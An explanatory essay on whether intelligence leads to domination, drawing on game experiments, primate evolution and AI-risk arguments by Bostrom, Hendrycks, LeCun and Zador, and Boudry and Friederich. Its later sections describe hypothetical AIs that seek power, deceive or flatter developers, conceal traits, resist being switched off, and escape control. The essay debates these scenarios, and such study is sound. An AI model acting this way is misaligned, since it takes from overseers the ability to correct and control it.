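The students Proto and colleagues studied usually knew nothing about their partners' ability, but in ordinary life we often have some idea of how clever another person is and may try to use it. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2024), Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues examined what happens when players know one another's test scores.

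They recruited 430 participants in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, 100 of whom played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and a 75% chance of another round. In half the conditions, players saw their own score on a visual reasoning test and a narrow range that contained their partner's score.

Lambrecht and colleagues estimate that, over the whole session, revealing the scores reduced cooperation in the opening round of a game by about 12 percentage points. The change was clearest among players who knew they had the higher score. The evidence was mixed for those with the lower score, though when the gap in scores was large, both players were less likely to cooperate in the opening round.

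Players with lower scores earned about 2.3 points less in opening rounds when scores were visible, while their higher-scoring partners made no reliable gain. It is not clear whether the higher scorers were trying to exploit their partners or were afraid of being let down by them. The published paper emphasises lack of trust. In a 2021 version, Lambrecht and colleagues wrote that the higher scorers were trying to earn more by not cooperating and eventually learned that it didn't work. Defecting because you think your partner isn't intelligent enough to cooperate is a different mistake from defecting because you think he is easy to exploit, but both lead to the same choice in the game.

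A second game, with 170 players, gave more direct evidence of an attempt to dominate. Both partners got nothing unless they agreed on one of two outcomes. One paid the first player 48 and the second 25, and the other reversed the amounts, so they could share the benefits fairly by taking turns. When scores were visible, the player with the higher score insisted on his preferred outcome about 6 percentage points more often.

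This didn't get the higher-scoring player his preferred outcome any more often. Pairs reached the lower-scoring player's preferred outcome less often and failed to agree more often. A high test score gave a player no extra power in the game, so he could only hope that his partner would give way.

Another 160 people played a version in which the less favoured player got 12 instead of 25. Here the higher-scoring players didn't become more insistent, and those with lower scores reached their preferred outcome about 5 percentage points more often. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that a payoff of 12 was too small for the less intelligent players to accept, which discouraged their partners from trying to impose it. This is a conjecture, but it fits Hobbes's view that the prospect of resistance restrains selfish people.

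These effects are modest, and a tendency to insist on getting one's way in one game but not in a very similar one is little evidence that intelligent people are domineering by nature. But the experiments do show that intelligence doesn't always make people better at cooperating. Students like those who cooperated well with anonymous partners cooperated less when they learned that they were the more intelligent of the pair.

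### Power as a means to other goals

A machine might seek power even if it were neither selfish nor greedy. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists several such means: staying in existence, preserving one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent doesn't need an urge to do any of these things. He points out that many people with different ambitions file tax returns, and that nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

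Even a modest goal could lead an agent to acquire a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it checks again, because there is still a tiny chance that it miscounted or that one is faulty. If checking doesn't set back any of its goals, it could go on acquiring resources for more checks forever.

However, resources aren't equally worth having for every agent. Bostrom's most dramatic predictions concern a machine that has no serious rivals and has technology that makes expansion easy. An agent that lacks such technology or faces competitors of similar power may find that gathering more resources isn't worthwhile. Bostrom admits that we don't fully understand how powerful rivals would change the argument.

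Being trusted can also be useful, as it is for the trader who trains himself to be honest. Bostrom suggests that an agent could earn trust by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting others verify the change. Hobbes's reply to the Foole gives a selfish man a reason to keep his agreements. Bostrom goes further, since his agent has a selfish reason to value promise-keeping for its own sake and so to stop being purely selfish.

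The difference matters when the balance of power changes. In the earlier illustration, an agent that cooperates only for advantage will attack once its chance of success passes 0.8. Bostrom warns that his pi-calculating machine might work peacefully with people until it expected to produce more digits by destroying them, and then take a "sinister turn". An agent that valued keeping its promises for its own sake would have a reason not to attack even when it could win.

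In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions how much follows from instrumental convergence. He uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if we picked its desires at random. He finds that it would be somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, protect its present desires and give it more choices later. He doesn't find a similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

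A defender of Bostrom can answer that nobody will pick a machine's desires at random. People will build machines to carry out large projects, most of which need resources. This is reasonable, but it bases the prediction on what people are likely to want from machines instead of on what almost any intelligent agent would do.

Wanting resources also doesn't always lead to taking them from others. Money helps with nearly every plan, yet most people who want more of it look for a job instead of robbing a bank. Some think robbery is wrong, and others think they would be caught. An agent that wanted the money only for its project and had no moral objection to robbery would still have to consider the guards, the police and whether anyone would do business with it afterwards. If none of these could stop it or set back its project, self-interest would give it no reason to prefer the job.

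## Did intelligence evolve for domination, and are cleverer animals crueller?

Evolution might have made intelligent animals domineering, even though self-interest doesn't push every intelligent agent towards domination. If apes became clever because the clever ones were better at controlling their rivals, natural selection probably favoured cleverness and a taste for power in the same animals. The two would then go together in nature even if neither caused the other.

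Large brains use a lot of energy, so biologists look for explanations of why intelligence evolved. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) point out in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* that the human brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 25% of the body's glucose and 20% of its oxygen. An animal that could manage with a smaller brain would be better off with one. Biologists have suggested that intelligence helps animals make tools, learn from others or attract mates. Perhaps the most influential idea is that animals need intelligence to deal with one another, but its supporters disagree about whether competing with rivals or cooperating with partners requires more of it.

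### Rivals and partners

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in *The social function of intellect* (1976) that apes seem much cleverer than they need to be to find food. He thought they needed their intelligence for social life, because an ape's rivals react to what it does, so it has to think ahead rather as a chess player does.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this idea in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), a collection that put more weight on deception and alliances. One of their best-known examples is a young baboon that watched an adult female dig up a root, looked around, and screamed as though she had attacked him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the root. If deception benefits the deceiver, other animals gain by becoming harder to deceive, which in turn favours better deceivers. Over many generations, this competition could increase intelligence. Byrne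 and Corp later reported in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004) that observers had recorded more deception in species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain.

The baboon may have learned his trick without any idea of what his mother believed. He could have screamed once in real fright, found himself alone with some food, and repeated the scream to get food again. A weak animal can also deceive a strong one, so deception isn't the same as domination. An animal that depends on allies has to give them some reason to stay. Humphrey himself thought the main role of intellect was to hold society together.

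On the cooperative account, animals became intelligent because they had to work with partners. Animals that exchange favours need to remember who returned them, and those that rear their young together need to coordinate feeding and carrying. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* describes a proposal by the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy that shared childcare set human ancestors apart from other apes. Ape mothers do almost all the childcare, whereas in human societies fathers, grandparents and others do about half of it after early infancy.

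*The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) suggests that sharing childcare made our ancestors readier to help without being asked. Combined with the intelligence apes already had, this readiness could have led to teaching, language and close collaboration. Marmosets and tamarins, which are small monkeys, also share infant care but have small brains, so shared care alone can't produce high intelligence. It might matter only in animals that are already fairly clever.

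### Simulating the evolution of intelligence

McNally and colleagues simulated players that could return favours or exploit one another. Each player had an artificial neural network, a program made of connected units called nodes, which set the probability that the player would cooperate in the next round. The researchers measured intelligence by the number of nodes, because extra nodes let a player remember and weigh more of what had happened. A player with no nodes could only cooperate every time or defect every time.

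In each population, 50 players met one another in repeated games. Those with higher scores left more offspring, but every node carried a penalty, like the cost of feeding a brain. Mutations added or removed nodes. McNally and colleagues ran this process for 50,000 generations, ten times with the prisoner's dilemma and ten times with the snowdrift game, using these payoffs:

| Outcome for a player | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
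|---|---|---|
| Defects while the partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Cooperates while the partner defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. Each wants the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. Some players will therefore cooperate even if they meet only once, whereas selfish players in a single prisoner's dilemma never will.

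Selection favoured intelligence most strongly when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single game, which was 0% in the prisoner's dilemma and 23% in the snowdrift game. A player needs a memory when there are some cooperators to find and some defectors to avoid, but not when everyone around it always defects. Many players evolved something like tit-for-tat, but often retaliated only after two or more defections. Others became "false cooperators", which cooperated at first and then defected.

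These results partly support both accounts. As strategies became more complex, selection favoured still more complex ones that could beat them, which is the arms race the Machiavellian account predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitative strategies drove the race while cooperation was rare, and more cooperative strategies drove it once cooperation was common. Players needed memory both to identify honest partners and to pass as honest while cheating.

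Greater intelligence didn't reliably make populations kinder. In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent populations cooperated somewhat less on average (a rank correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game they cooperated more, but the difference was almost too small to matter (0.009). Intelligence raised the highest level of cooperation populations reached, but it also made cooperation fluctuate more. When nearly everyone cooperated, unconditional cooperators could spread because they avoided the fitness penalty of a brain, and defectors could then exploit them.

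The simulated players couldn't fight, form gangs or look after infants, so McNally and colleagues tested only part of each account. Their model can't show whether intelligence evolved for domination by force. The players also had no way to think about what their partners wanted. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that infers the desires and beliefs behind other players' behaviour and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. This agent caused cooperation to emerge in their simulations. A con man also needs to understand other people's minds, so this ability could have evolved through both trust and fraud.

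### Reactive and planned aggression

In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the anthropologist Wrangham (2017) distinguishes reactive from proactive aggression. Reactive aggression is an emotional response to a threat or provocation, as when a man punches someone who has insulted him. Proactive aggression is a planned attack, such as an ambush, carried out for a reward. Wrangham thinks that people are much less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees are, but that both species are highly prone to proactive aggression, unlike bonobos.

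He told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the two kinds of aggression involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, so natural selection can change one without the other. As evidence, he mentioned breeds of rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression. If he is right, a species can be calm in everyday life and still very dangerous.

Planning makes killing less risky for the attackers because they can choose when to attack and whom. Suppose a fight between two equally strong males leaves each with a 30% chance of a serious wound. If eight males ambush a lone victim, and he seriously wounds one of them in 8% of such attacks, each attacker's risk is only 1%. A small gain in territory might be worth a 1% risk but not a 30% one.

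Chimpanzees do attack when they outnumber their victims. Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and counted 152 killings, of which observers saw 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. Males made up 92% of the attackers. About two-thirds of the killings were attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victims by eight to one. The rate of killing was unrelated to human disturbance, which some researchers had blamed. In Scientific American's *Why Chimpanzees Kill*, Wilson links lethal aggression to an imbalance of power that lets one group kill members of another with little risk to themselves.

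Killing neighbours can bring chimpanzees large benefits. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees killed at least 21 of their neighbours in coordinated attacks and enlarged their territory by 22%. The females then gave birth more often and more of their infants survived, according to research described in ASU News' *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025). This evidence comes from one community, but it shows how selection could favour males who join such attacks.

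Killing in groups doesn't necessarily require much intelligence. Wolves, meerkats, banded mongooses and some ants kill members of rival groups together, and an ant colony can overwhelm its neighbours without any ant working out the odds.

People can plan much more flexibly because they can talk. Wrangham (2019) argues in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* that language allowed weaker men to conspire against violent and domineering ones and kill them safely. In many mobile hunter-gatherer societies, he says, coalitions of men restrain would-be despots and execute them if milder measures fail. If such executions continued for 300,000 years, they would have removed many of the most hot-tempered men. Wrangham calls this self-domestication, because breeders who select animals for tameness also select against reactive aggression.

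On this account, intelligence helped people to defeat domination based on individual strength. But the same men could use the same method against a harmless person they disliked, or against a neighbouring group. Wrangham estimates that fights are 100 to 1,000 times less frequent within human groups than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos, while hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees die in attacks between groups at similar rates. He admits that his theory is hard to test, since nobody knows when people acquired the necessary language.

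*Honor in the Wild* describes self-control as the link between the two changes. Self-control helps people hold back when provoked and wait for the right moment to attack. The patience that kept the higher-scoring students in Proto and colleagues' study cooperating would also make men in an ambush more effective killers.

### Killing across mammals

If intelligence generally made animals violent, we would expect cleverer species to kill more of their own kind. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) compiled the causes of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. It found that animals killed their own kind in almost 40% of those species, and that these killings accounted for about 0.3% of deaths on average.

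Closely related species tended to have similar rates, so the researchers could estimate the rates of extinct ancestors from the family tree. They estimated 2.3% near the origin of the primates and 1.8% for the ancestor of the apes. They also used the tree to predict a rate of about 2% for humans, which is close to what they found for prehistoric bands and tribes.

Primates are clever and kill one another fairly often, but such killing was uncommon among whales (a group that includes dolphins), rabbits and bats. Gómez told Pacific Standard, in *The Nature of Human Violence*, that he had found high levels in rhinos, ground squirrels, marmots and horses. Killing doesn't seem to rise with intelligence in these examples, though Gómez and colleagues didn't test for a link with intelligence or brain size.

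They did test social life and territory, and found more killing in social species and in territorial ones. If intelligence usually evolves in social animals, and social animals have more opportunities to kill one another, clever species might kill more even if intelligence had no effect. To link killing to intelligence, researchers would have to compare clever and less clever species with similar social lives.

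The figures also combine infanticide, cannibalism and fights over mates with accidental injuries and the deaths of infants whose mothers abandoned them. We can therefore infer little from a high rate about whether the animals meant to kill, and nothing about whether they enjoyed it.

Human rates of lethal violence also changed too quickly for evolution to be a likely explanation. Gómez and colleagues found that they were above the predicted 2% in most historical periods, fell markedly in the modern age, and were below the prediction in societies with a state. People in medieval Europe were presumably born with much the same abilities as people there today.

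### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, about equally close to us, and they seem to be similarly intelligent. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (2010), Herrmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes, and bonobos on tasks that required understanding others, but that the two species otherwise performed similarly. If intelligence made apes violent, the two species should be about equally violent.

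Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, compared 101 chimpanzees in nine groups with 88 bonobos in thirteen groups at European zoos. Observers recorded 3,243 acts of aggression directed at particular individuals, including charges, threats, bites and blows. The researchers found no overall difference between the species, whether they counted all aggression or only acts that led to physical contact.

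Male chimpanzees, however, were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Female bonobos directed more aggression at males than female chimpanzees did. Aggression also varied widely between groups of the same species. Bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive.

Field studies conflict on whether bonobo or chimpanzee males are more aggressive. Bryon and colleagues describe one in which bonobo males at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were about three times as aggressive as chimpanzee males at Gombe in Tanzania. Another found more physical aggression among chimpanzee males at Kalinzu in Uganda than among bonobo males at Wamba in the Congo. Each study covered fewer than 30 males, and differences between groups could explain the disagreement.

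Wrangham believes that bonobos, like people, have evolved to be less reactive. Bryon and colleagues found that, among zoo animals, male bonobos were about as aggressive as male chimpanzees, and they think this counts against his view. He could reply that zoo animals live in unusual groups with plenty of food. They also have no neighbouring groups on which to plan attacks.

Bonobos and chimpanzees differ much more clearly in how often they kill their own kind. Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities, although researchers have watched fewer bonobos than chimpanzees. Bryon and colleagues mention possible explanations, including the more even supply of food in bonobo forests and the alliances through which female bonobos keep males in check. The two species have similar intelligence and, at least in zoos, quarrel about equally often, so intelligence can't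 explain why only chimpanzees regularly kill their neighbours.

### Which animals help?

Burkart and colleagues tested whether cleverer primates are more generous. They put a sliding board outside the animals' enclosure, with a handle at one end and food at the other. An animal that pulled and held the handle brought the food within reach of its companions but couldn't take any itself. The researchers measured how often each group delivered food in the last two test sessions, after the animals had had plenty of opportunity to learn how the board worked.

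Researchers tested giving in 24 groups from 15 species, including three groups of Swiss kindergarten children. The best predictor of giving was how much animals other than the mother cared for infants. Lion tamarins, which share infant care, delivered food in almost every trial. Species with larger brains gave slightly less, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for shared care. The children gave about as much as the extent of shared childcare in humans would predict.

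The result depends on a small sample. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* notes that 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group. One group could easily be unrepresentative of its species, given how much Bryon and colleagues' zoo groups varied within each species. The experiment also measured only unprompted giving, and Burkart and colleagues accept that other apes may help when a companion signals that it needs something.

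We should also be careful about inferring motive. Marmosets seem to give food away deliberately. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes how an adult holds out food, calls the infants and waits for them to take it. But in species that share infant care, helpers are often related to the young, and in some species others punish those who don't help. An animal that feeds infants out of affection would score the same as one that feeds them out of fear.

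Chimpanzees gave little but weren't spiteful in two sets of experiments by Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007). In *Chimpanzees are rational maximizers in an ultimatum game*, one chimpanzee chose between two ways of dividing ten raisins, and another could accept or refuse. The first usually chose the division that gave it more. The second accepted almost any offer above zero, whereas people often refuse offers they consider unfair. The method affects the results, since Proctor and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game*, used tokens instead and found that chimpanzees often chose equal shares when they needed the partner's agreement.

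*Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* describes an experiment in which a chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table holding another's food. It did so most often when the other had stolen that food from it. When an experimenter had moved the food to the other animal, the chimpanzee was no more likely to collapse the table than when it had lost nothing to the other. This looks like retaliation for theft, which can protect an animal's food in future, rather than a wish to see others worse off.

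Animals with much smaller brains sometimes help too. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) placed a rat in a cage with a companion trapped in a tube. Of 30 rats, 23 learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 when the tube was empty or contained a toy. Rats that could also open a tube of chocolate often left some for their companion. Silberberg and colleagues (2014) argued that the rats may simply want company, which would be a selfish reason to open the door.

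Brucks and von Bayern (2020) compared two kinds of parrot in *Parrots Voluntarily Help Each Other to Obtain Food Rewards*. One bird had tokens but couldn't trade them for food, while its neighbour could trade but had no tokens. Seven of eight African grey parrots passed tokens to the neighbour, but blue-headed macaws generally did not. Both species have large brains, so intelligence is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Helping in these experiments, as in Burkart and colleagues' results, seems to depend more on how a species lives than on how clever it is.

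### LeCun and Zador on the drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compare species to argue against a popular fear of machines. They say that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two were connected in our own evolution. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. But the drive itself came from natural selection, they argue, and intelligence doesn't produce it any more than horns do.

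The comparison with horns is helpful, but their argument leaves open whether intelligence is a sign of a domineering past, even if it doesn't cause domineering behaviour. Horns don't make a ram want to fight, but rams have them because their ancestors fought. If we found the skull of an unknown horned animal, we could reasonably guess that it fought too. How reliable a sign intelligence is depends on how often it evolved through contests for power, and on what happened in species where it did not.

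LeCun and Zador suggest that clever animals such as elephants and orangutans might have given us a different idea of intelligence. They say that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or matriarchs. *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants in a productive habitat* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2017) supports this, but it compares them with African savannah elephants, which do have hierarchies in which older females usually dominate younger ones. The researchers had expected less hierarchy among the Asian elephants because their food was more plentiful and reliable, which left them less to compete over.

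LeCun and Zador therefore picked the elephant that better suits their argument, but comparing both kinds still supports it. The two kinds of elephant are probably about equally intelligent, yet they differ in how much females dominate one another. As with chimpanzees and bonobos, we need something other than intelligence to explain the difference.

The claim that female orangutans don't seek dominance is too simple. Orangutans spend most of their time alone, so they have few chances to dominate each other. But *The dark side of the red ape* (Marzec et al., 2016) reported that a young female in Borneo, helped by a male, attacked an older female, who died of her wounds about two weeks later. This was a very rare event, but it shows that competition between females can be fatal in a mostly solitary ape.

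The Scientific American article also suggests that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Male elephants and orangutans fight over females, which is consistent with this. Bonobos fit the pattern less well, because females gain high rank by supporting one another and males receive much of the aggression. Testosterone may affect how readily an animal fights, but whether fighting brings it power also depends on its allies.

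LeCun and Zador conclude from this that machines won't want to take over, because they didn't evolve by natural selection. The animal evidence supports their view that a drive to dominate doesn't come with intelligence. But a machine could still seek power as a means to another goal, as Bostrom suggests, or acquire the drive because training or competition between machines rewards it.

### Can an animal be cruel?

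None of the killings described so far is clearly cruel in the strict sense. A chimpanzee that joins a raid may want territory, or may just be excited. To be cruel, it would have to want its victim to suffer, and for that it would need some grasp of what suffering is.

Nell, who defines cruelty more broadly, traces human cruelty to hunting. He argues that predators evolved to find struggle, blood and death exciting because this kept them going through hard, dangerous hunts. Early human hunters had similar feelings. On his account, cruelty itself appeared about 1.5 million years ago, when our ancestors began to use pain to gain and keep power over others.

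This could explain why violence is exciting, but delight in suffering needs a further explanation. George Ainslie made a similar point in *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy*, a commentary published with Nell's article in 2006. He distinguished the thrill of hunting or battle from savouring a victim's pain. A wolf could feel the thrill without knowing that a deer feels anything. He suggested that people are sometimes cruel to those who tempt them to sympathise with traits they are trying to resist in themselves. A man ashamed of his own fear, for example, might torment a frightened boy. If so, this kind of cruelty depends on being able to feel what the victim feels.

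A cat plays with a mouse much as it plays with a ball of wool, so its apparent cruelty may only be play. The cases that look most like real cruelty involve cleverer animals. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Wolfgang Köhler described captive chimpanzees that used bread to lure hens to the fence of their enclosure and then jabbed them with a stick or a piece of wire. The chimpanzees evidently planned this and seemed to enjoy it, and they gained no food.

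Even so, the chimpanzees may have enjoyed the squawking and flapping rather than the pain. An experimenter could test this by offering them a mechanical hen that jumped and squawked as well as a live one. If they enjoyed it equally, they probably didn't want the hen to suffer. If they preferred the live hen, that would be some evidence of cruelty, but they might also prefer it because it moved less predictably.

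The same understanding allows an animal to be compassionate. Primatologists have often seen a chimpanzee put an arm around the loser of a fight. It may see that the loser is distressed and want to comfort him, though a simpler explanation is possible here too. An animal that couldn't recognise distress at all could neither try to relieve it nor enjoy it. Simpler kinds of help need less understanding. A marmoset, for example, can feed a begging infant without thinking about how hunger feels.

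Cruelty in the strict sense may therefore be possible only for fairly intelligent animals. Suppose that 10 species in every 100 can understand that another animal is suffering, and that only one of those ten is ever cruel. Cruelty would then be a marker of intelligence when we compared species, because every cruel species would be clever, but nine out of ten clever species would never be cruel. To learn whether the crueller members of a cruel species were cleverer than the kind ones, we would have to test them individually.

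## Do competition and social life reward domination?

LeCun and Zador expect machines to lack a drive to dominate because natural selection didn't make them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape them anyway. Companies and armed forces compete to have the most effective AI systems, and he thinks this will favour systems that deceive people and gain power over them. His argument depends on what competition rewards, so it could be right even if intelligence alone doesn't make anyone domineering.

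### Selection without genes

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes.

1. Individuals vary.
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. Different firms build different systems and adapt them to different jobs. They base new systems on the code, data and designs of old ones. They copy the systems that succeed and abandon the rest.

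Hendrycks also argues that natural selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers then become ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would soon disappear. The lions needn't intend anything selfish, so this idea is much wider than greed or cruelty. Hendrycks says that an AI system often behaves selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, but by that standard a tractor that replaces farm workers might also count as selfish.

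Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The rival's system has more options, so it will sometimes make money where the law-abiding one can't. A business can also easily switch off a system that does one minor job, but not one that runs its accounts, orders and payroll. Hendrycks expects the systems that survive to be good at making themselves hard to remove.

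The Price equation, which he cites, describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. If every copy is exact, it reduces to:

Change in the average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an agent has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

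Suppose that 10 of 100 agents cut legal corners (z = 1) and the other 90 don't (z = 0). In each round, a corner-cutter leaves 1.2 copies on average and an honest agent leaves 1. In the first round, the covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the mean number of copies, w̄, is 1.02. The corner-cutters' share therefore rises by 0.018 / 1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, from 10% to about 11.8%. After 20 rounds it is about 81%.

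Now suppose inspectors catch a quarter of the corner-cutters in each round, and nobody copies the ones they catch. Corner-cutters then leave 0.9 copies each on average, and after 20 rounds their share falls to about 1.3%. They spread only if the inspectors catch fewer than one in six.

Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether selfish systems will spread. We also need to know what people reward and how often they notice wrongdoing. Hendrycks thinks competition will make people careless, because a firm that checks every decision will lose to one that lets its AI system work without those checks.

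As evidence, he describes how developers have given up safety for performance. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and language models acquired skills that nobody had planned. These examples show that developers accept systems they understand less well if those systems perform better, but not that the systems have become more selfish, although selfishness would be harder to detect in them.

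### Kinship, reciprocity and groups

Evolution has also produced a great deal of kindness. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with members of their group that failed to feed. Hendrycks concludes that most of the processes behind this kindness would make machines kind to one another rather than to people.

Animals often help relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping can spread if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises and c is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so the gene can spread if giving up one offspring allows a sister to raise more than two extra. Between people and machines r is roughly zero, so no benefit to us would be large enough for the rule to favor machines helping us. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related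 to cows than to AI systems, and that we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us the way we treat cows.

Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer the other. People cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks that machines far more capable than us would have as little reason to cooperate with us. Hobbes's answer to the Foole has the same weakness, because it doesn't apply to someone who doesn't need allies. At present people own the computers and the power stations, so they have plenty to offer. How long that lasts depends partly on how much of this infrastructure they hand over to machines.

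Groups of cooperators can outcompete groups of cheats. But a group of people and machines would lose to a group of machines alone unless the people contributed something useful. Competition between groups can also make animals more vicious toward outsiders, as it seems to have done in chimpanzees.

Hendrycks doesn't think a bad outcome is certain. He has more hope for well-designed incentives, built-in constraints similar to a conscience, and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters, much as the hunter-gatherers Wrangham describes did against violent men. He also accepts that global coordination could reduce the competition his argument depends on.

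### The comparison with dog breeding

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Selection made spaniels docile but lions selfish, mainly because people decided which spaniels had puppies.

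Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and they think AI systems are domesticated in this sense. GPT-5 exists because GPT-4's developers decided what to build next, not because GPT-4 competed with other programs in the wild. Developers can be expected to weed out systems that seem deceptive or hungry for power. Heylighen agrees, and thinks that selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive, to the point of flattering their users.

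Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select the most lethal machines. A guard dog can obey its owner and still attack everyone else, and a landlord might prefer an AI agent that intimidates his tenants. Domestication gives us some reason to expect obedient machines, but if their owners want to dominate other people, the machines may be selected for helping them do it.

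Hendrycks could also say that competing developers have less control than breeders do. Boudry and Friederich reply with examples of competitive industries that became safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich credit consumer preferences, regulation and liability for such improvements.

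But airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because they will be on the plane. Many people harmed by an AI system may never have chosen or paid for it. Regulation could protect them, but Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, because it has so many uses and its inner workings are hard to understand. They add that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but they were selecting for what they wanted.

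Unlike dogs, AI systems may also be able to work out what their breeders are looking for and conceal anything that would count against them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so concealment can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer for deliberate deception, but deceptive behaviour can also evolve without any motive, as it did in moths whose wings fool predators. Hendrycks points out that a system may succeed by merely appearing useful. If users can't tell good advice from flattery, they may keep choosing a system that flatters them.

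Boudry and Friederich concede Hendrycks's conclusion in one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing time over many generations, they would probably evolve a drive to preserve themselves and dominate others, and would resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that it could be a grave danger. They say it might happen by accident or because somebody arranged it.

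They are less worried about machines that design their own successors, because such machines don't select blindly. This is only a little reassuring, because dogs became docile under breeders who wanted docile dogs, and a machine might want something else in its successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will control reproduction at least initially, by deciding which systems get computing resources, but leaves open how long this will last.

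Their reply also covers only drives produced by selection. They deliberately set aside instrumental convergence, so they don't rule out that a docile machine might gather power because the task its owner gave it requires power.

### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI systems that can evolve. (This Müller is not the philosopher who wrote with Cannon.) In the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which people lose control. They write that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

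Competition can reward exploitation even among agents that have nothing we would ordinarily call intelligence. In Tierra, a simulated environment, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes how this kind of digital evolution produces parasites, and parasites that live on other parasites.

Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers choose cows for traits that don't help them escape, such as the taste of their milk. Developers choose AI systems for their cognitive ability, and people need to be cleverer than the systems to stay in control. Boudry replies that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control.

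Chess computers show that a machine can become far better at a difficult task without wanting to rule. But they deal only with positions on a board. A system that can write software and predict what its developers will do has abilities that would help it escape if it ever had a reason to.

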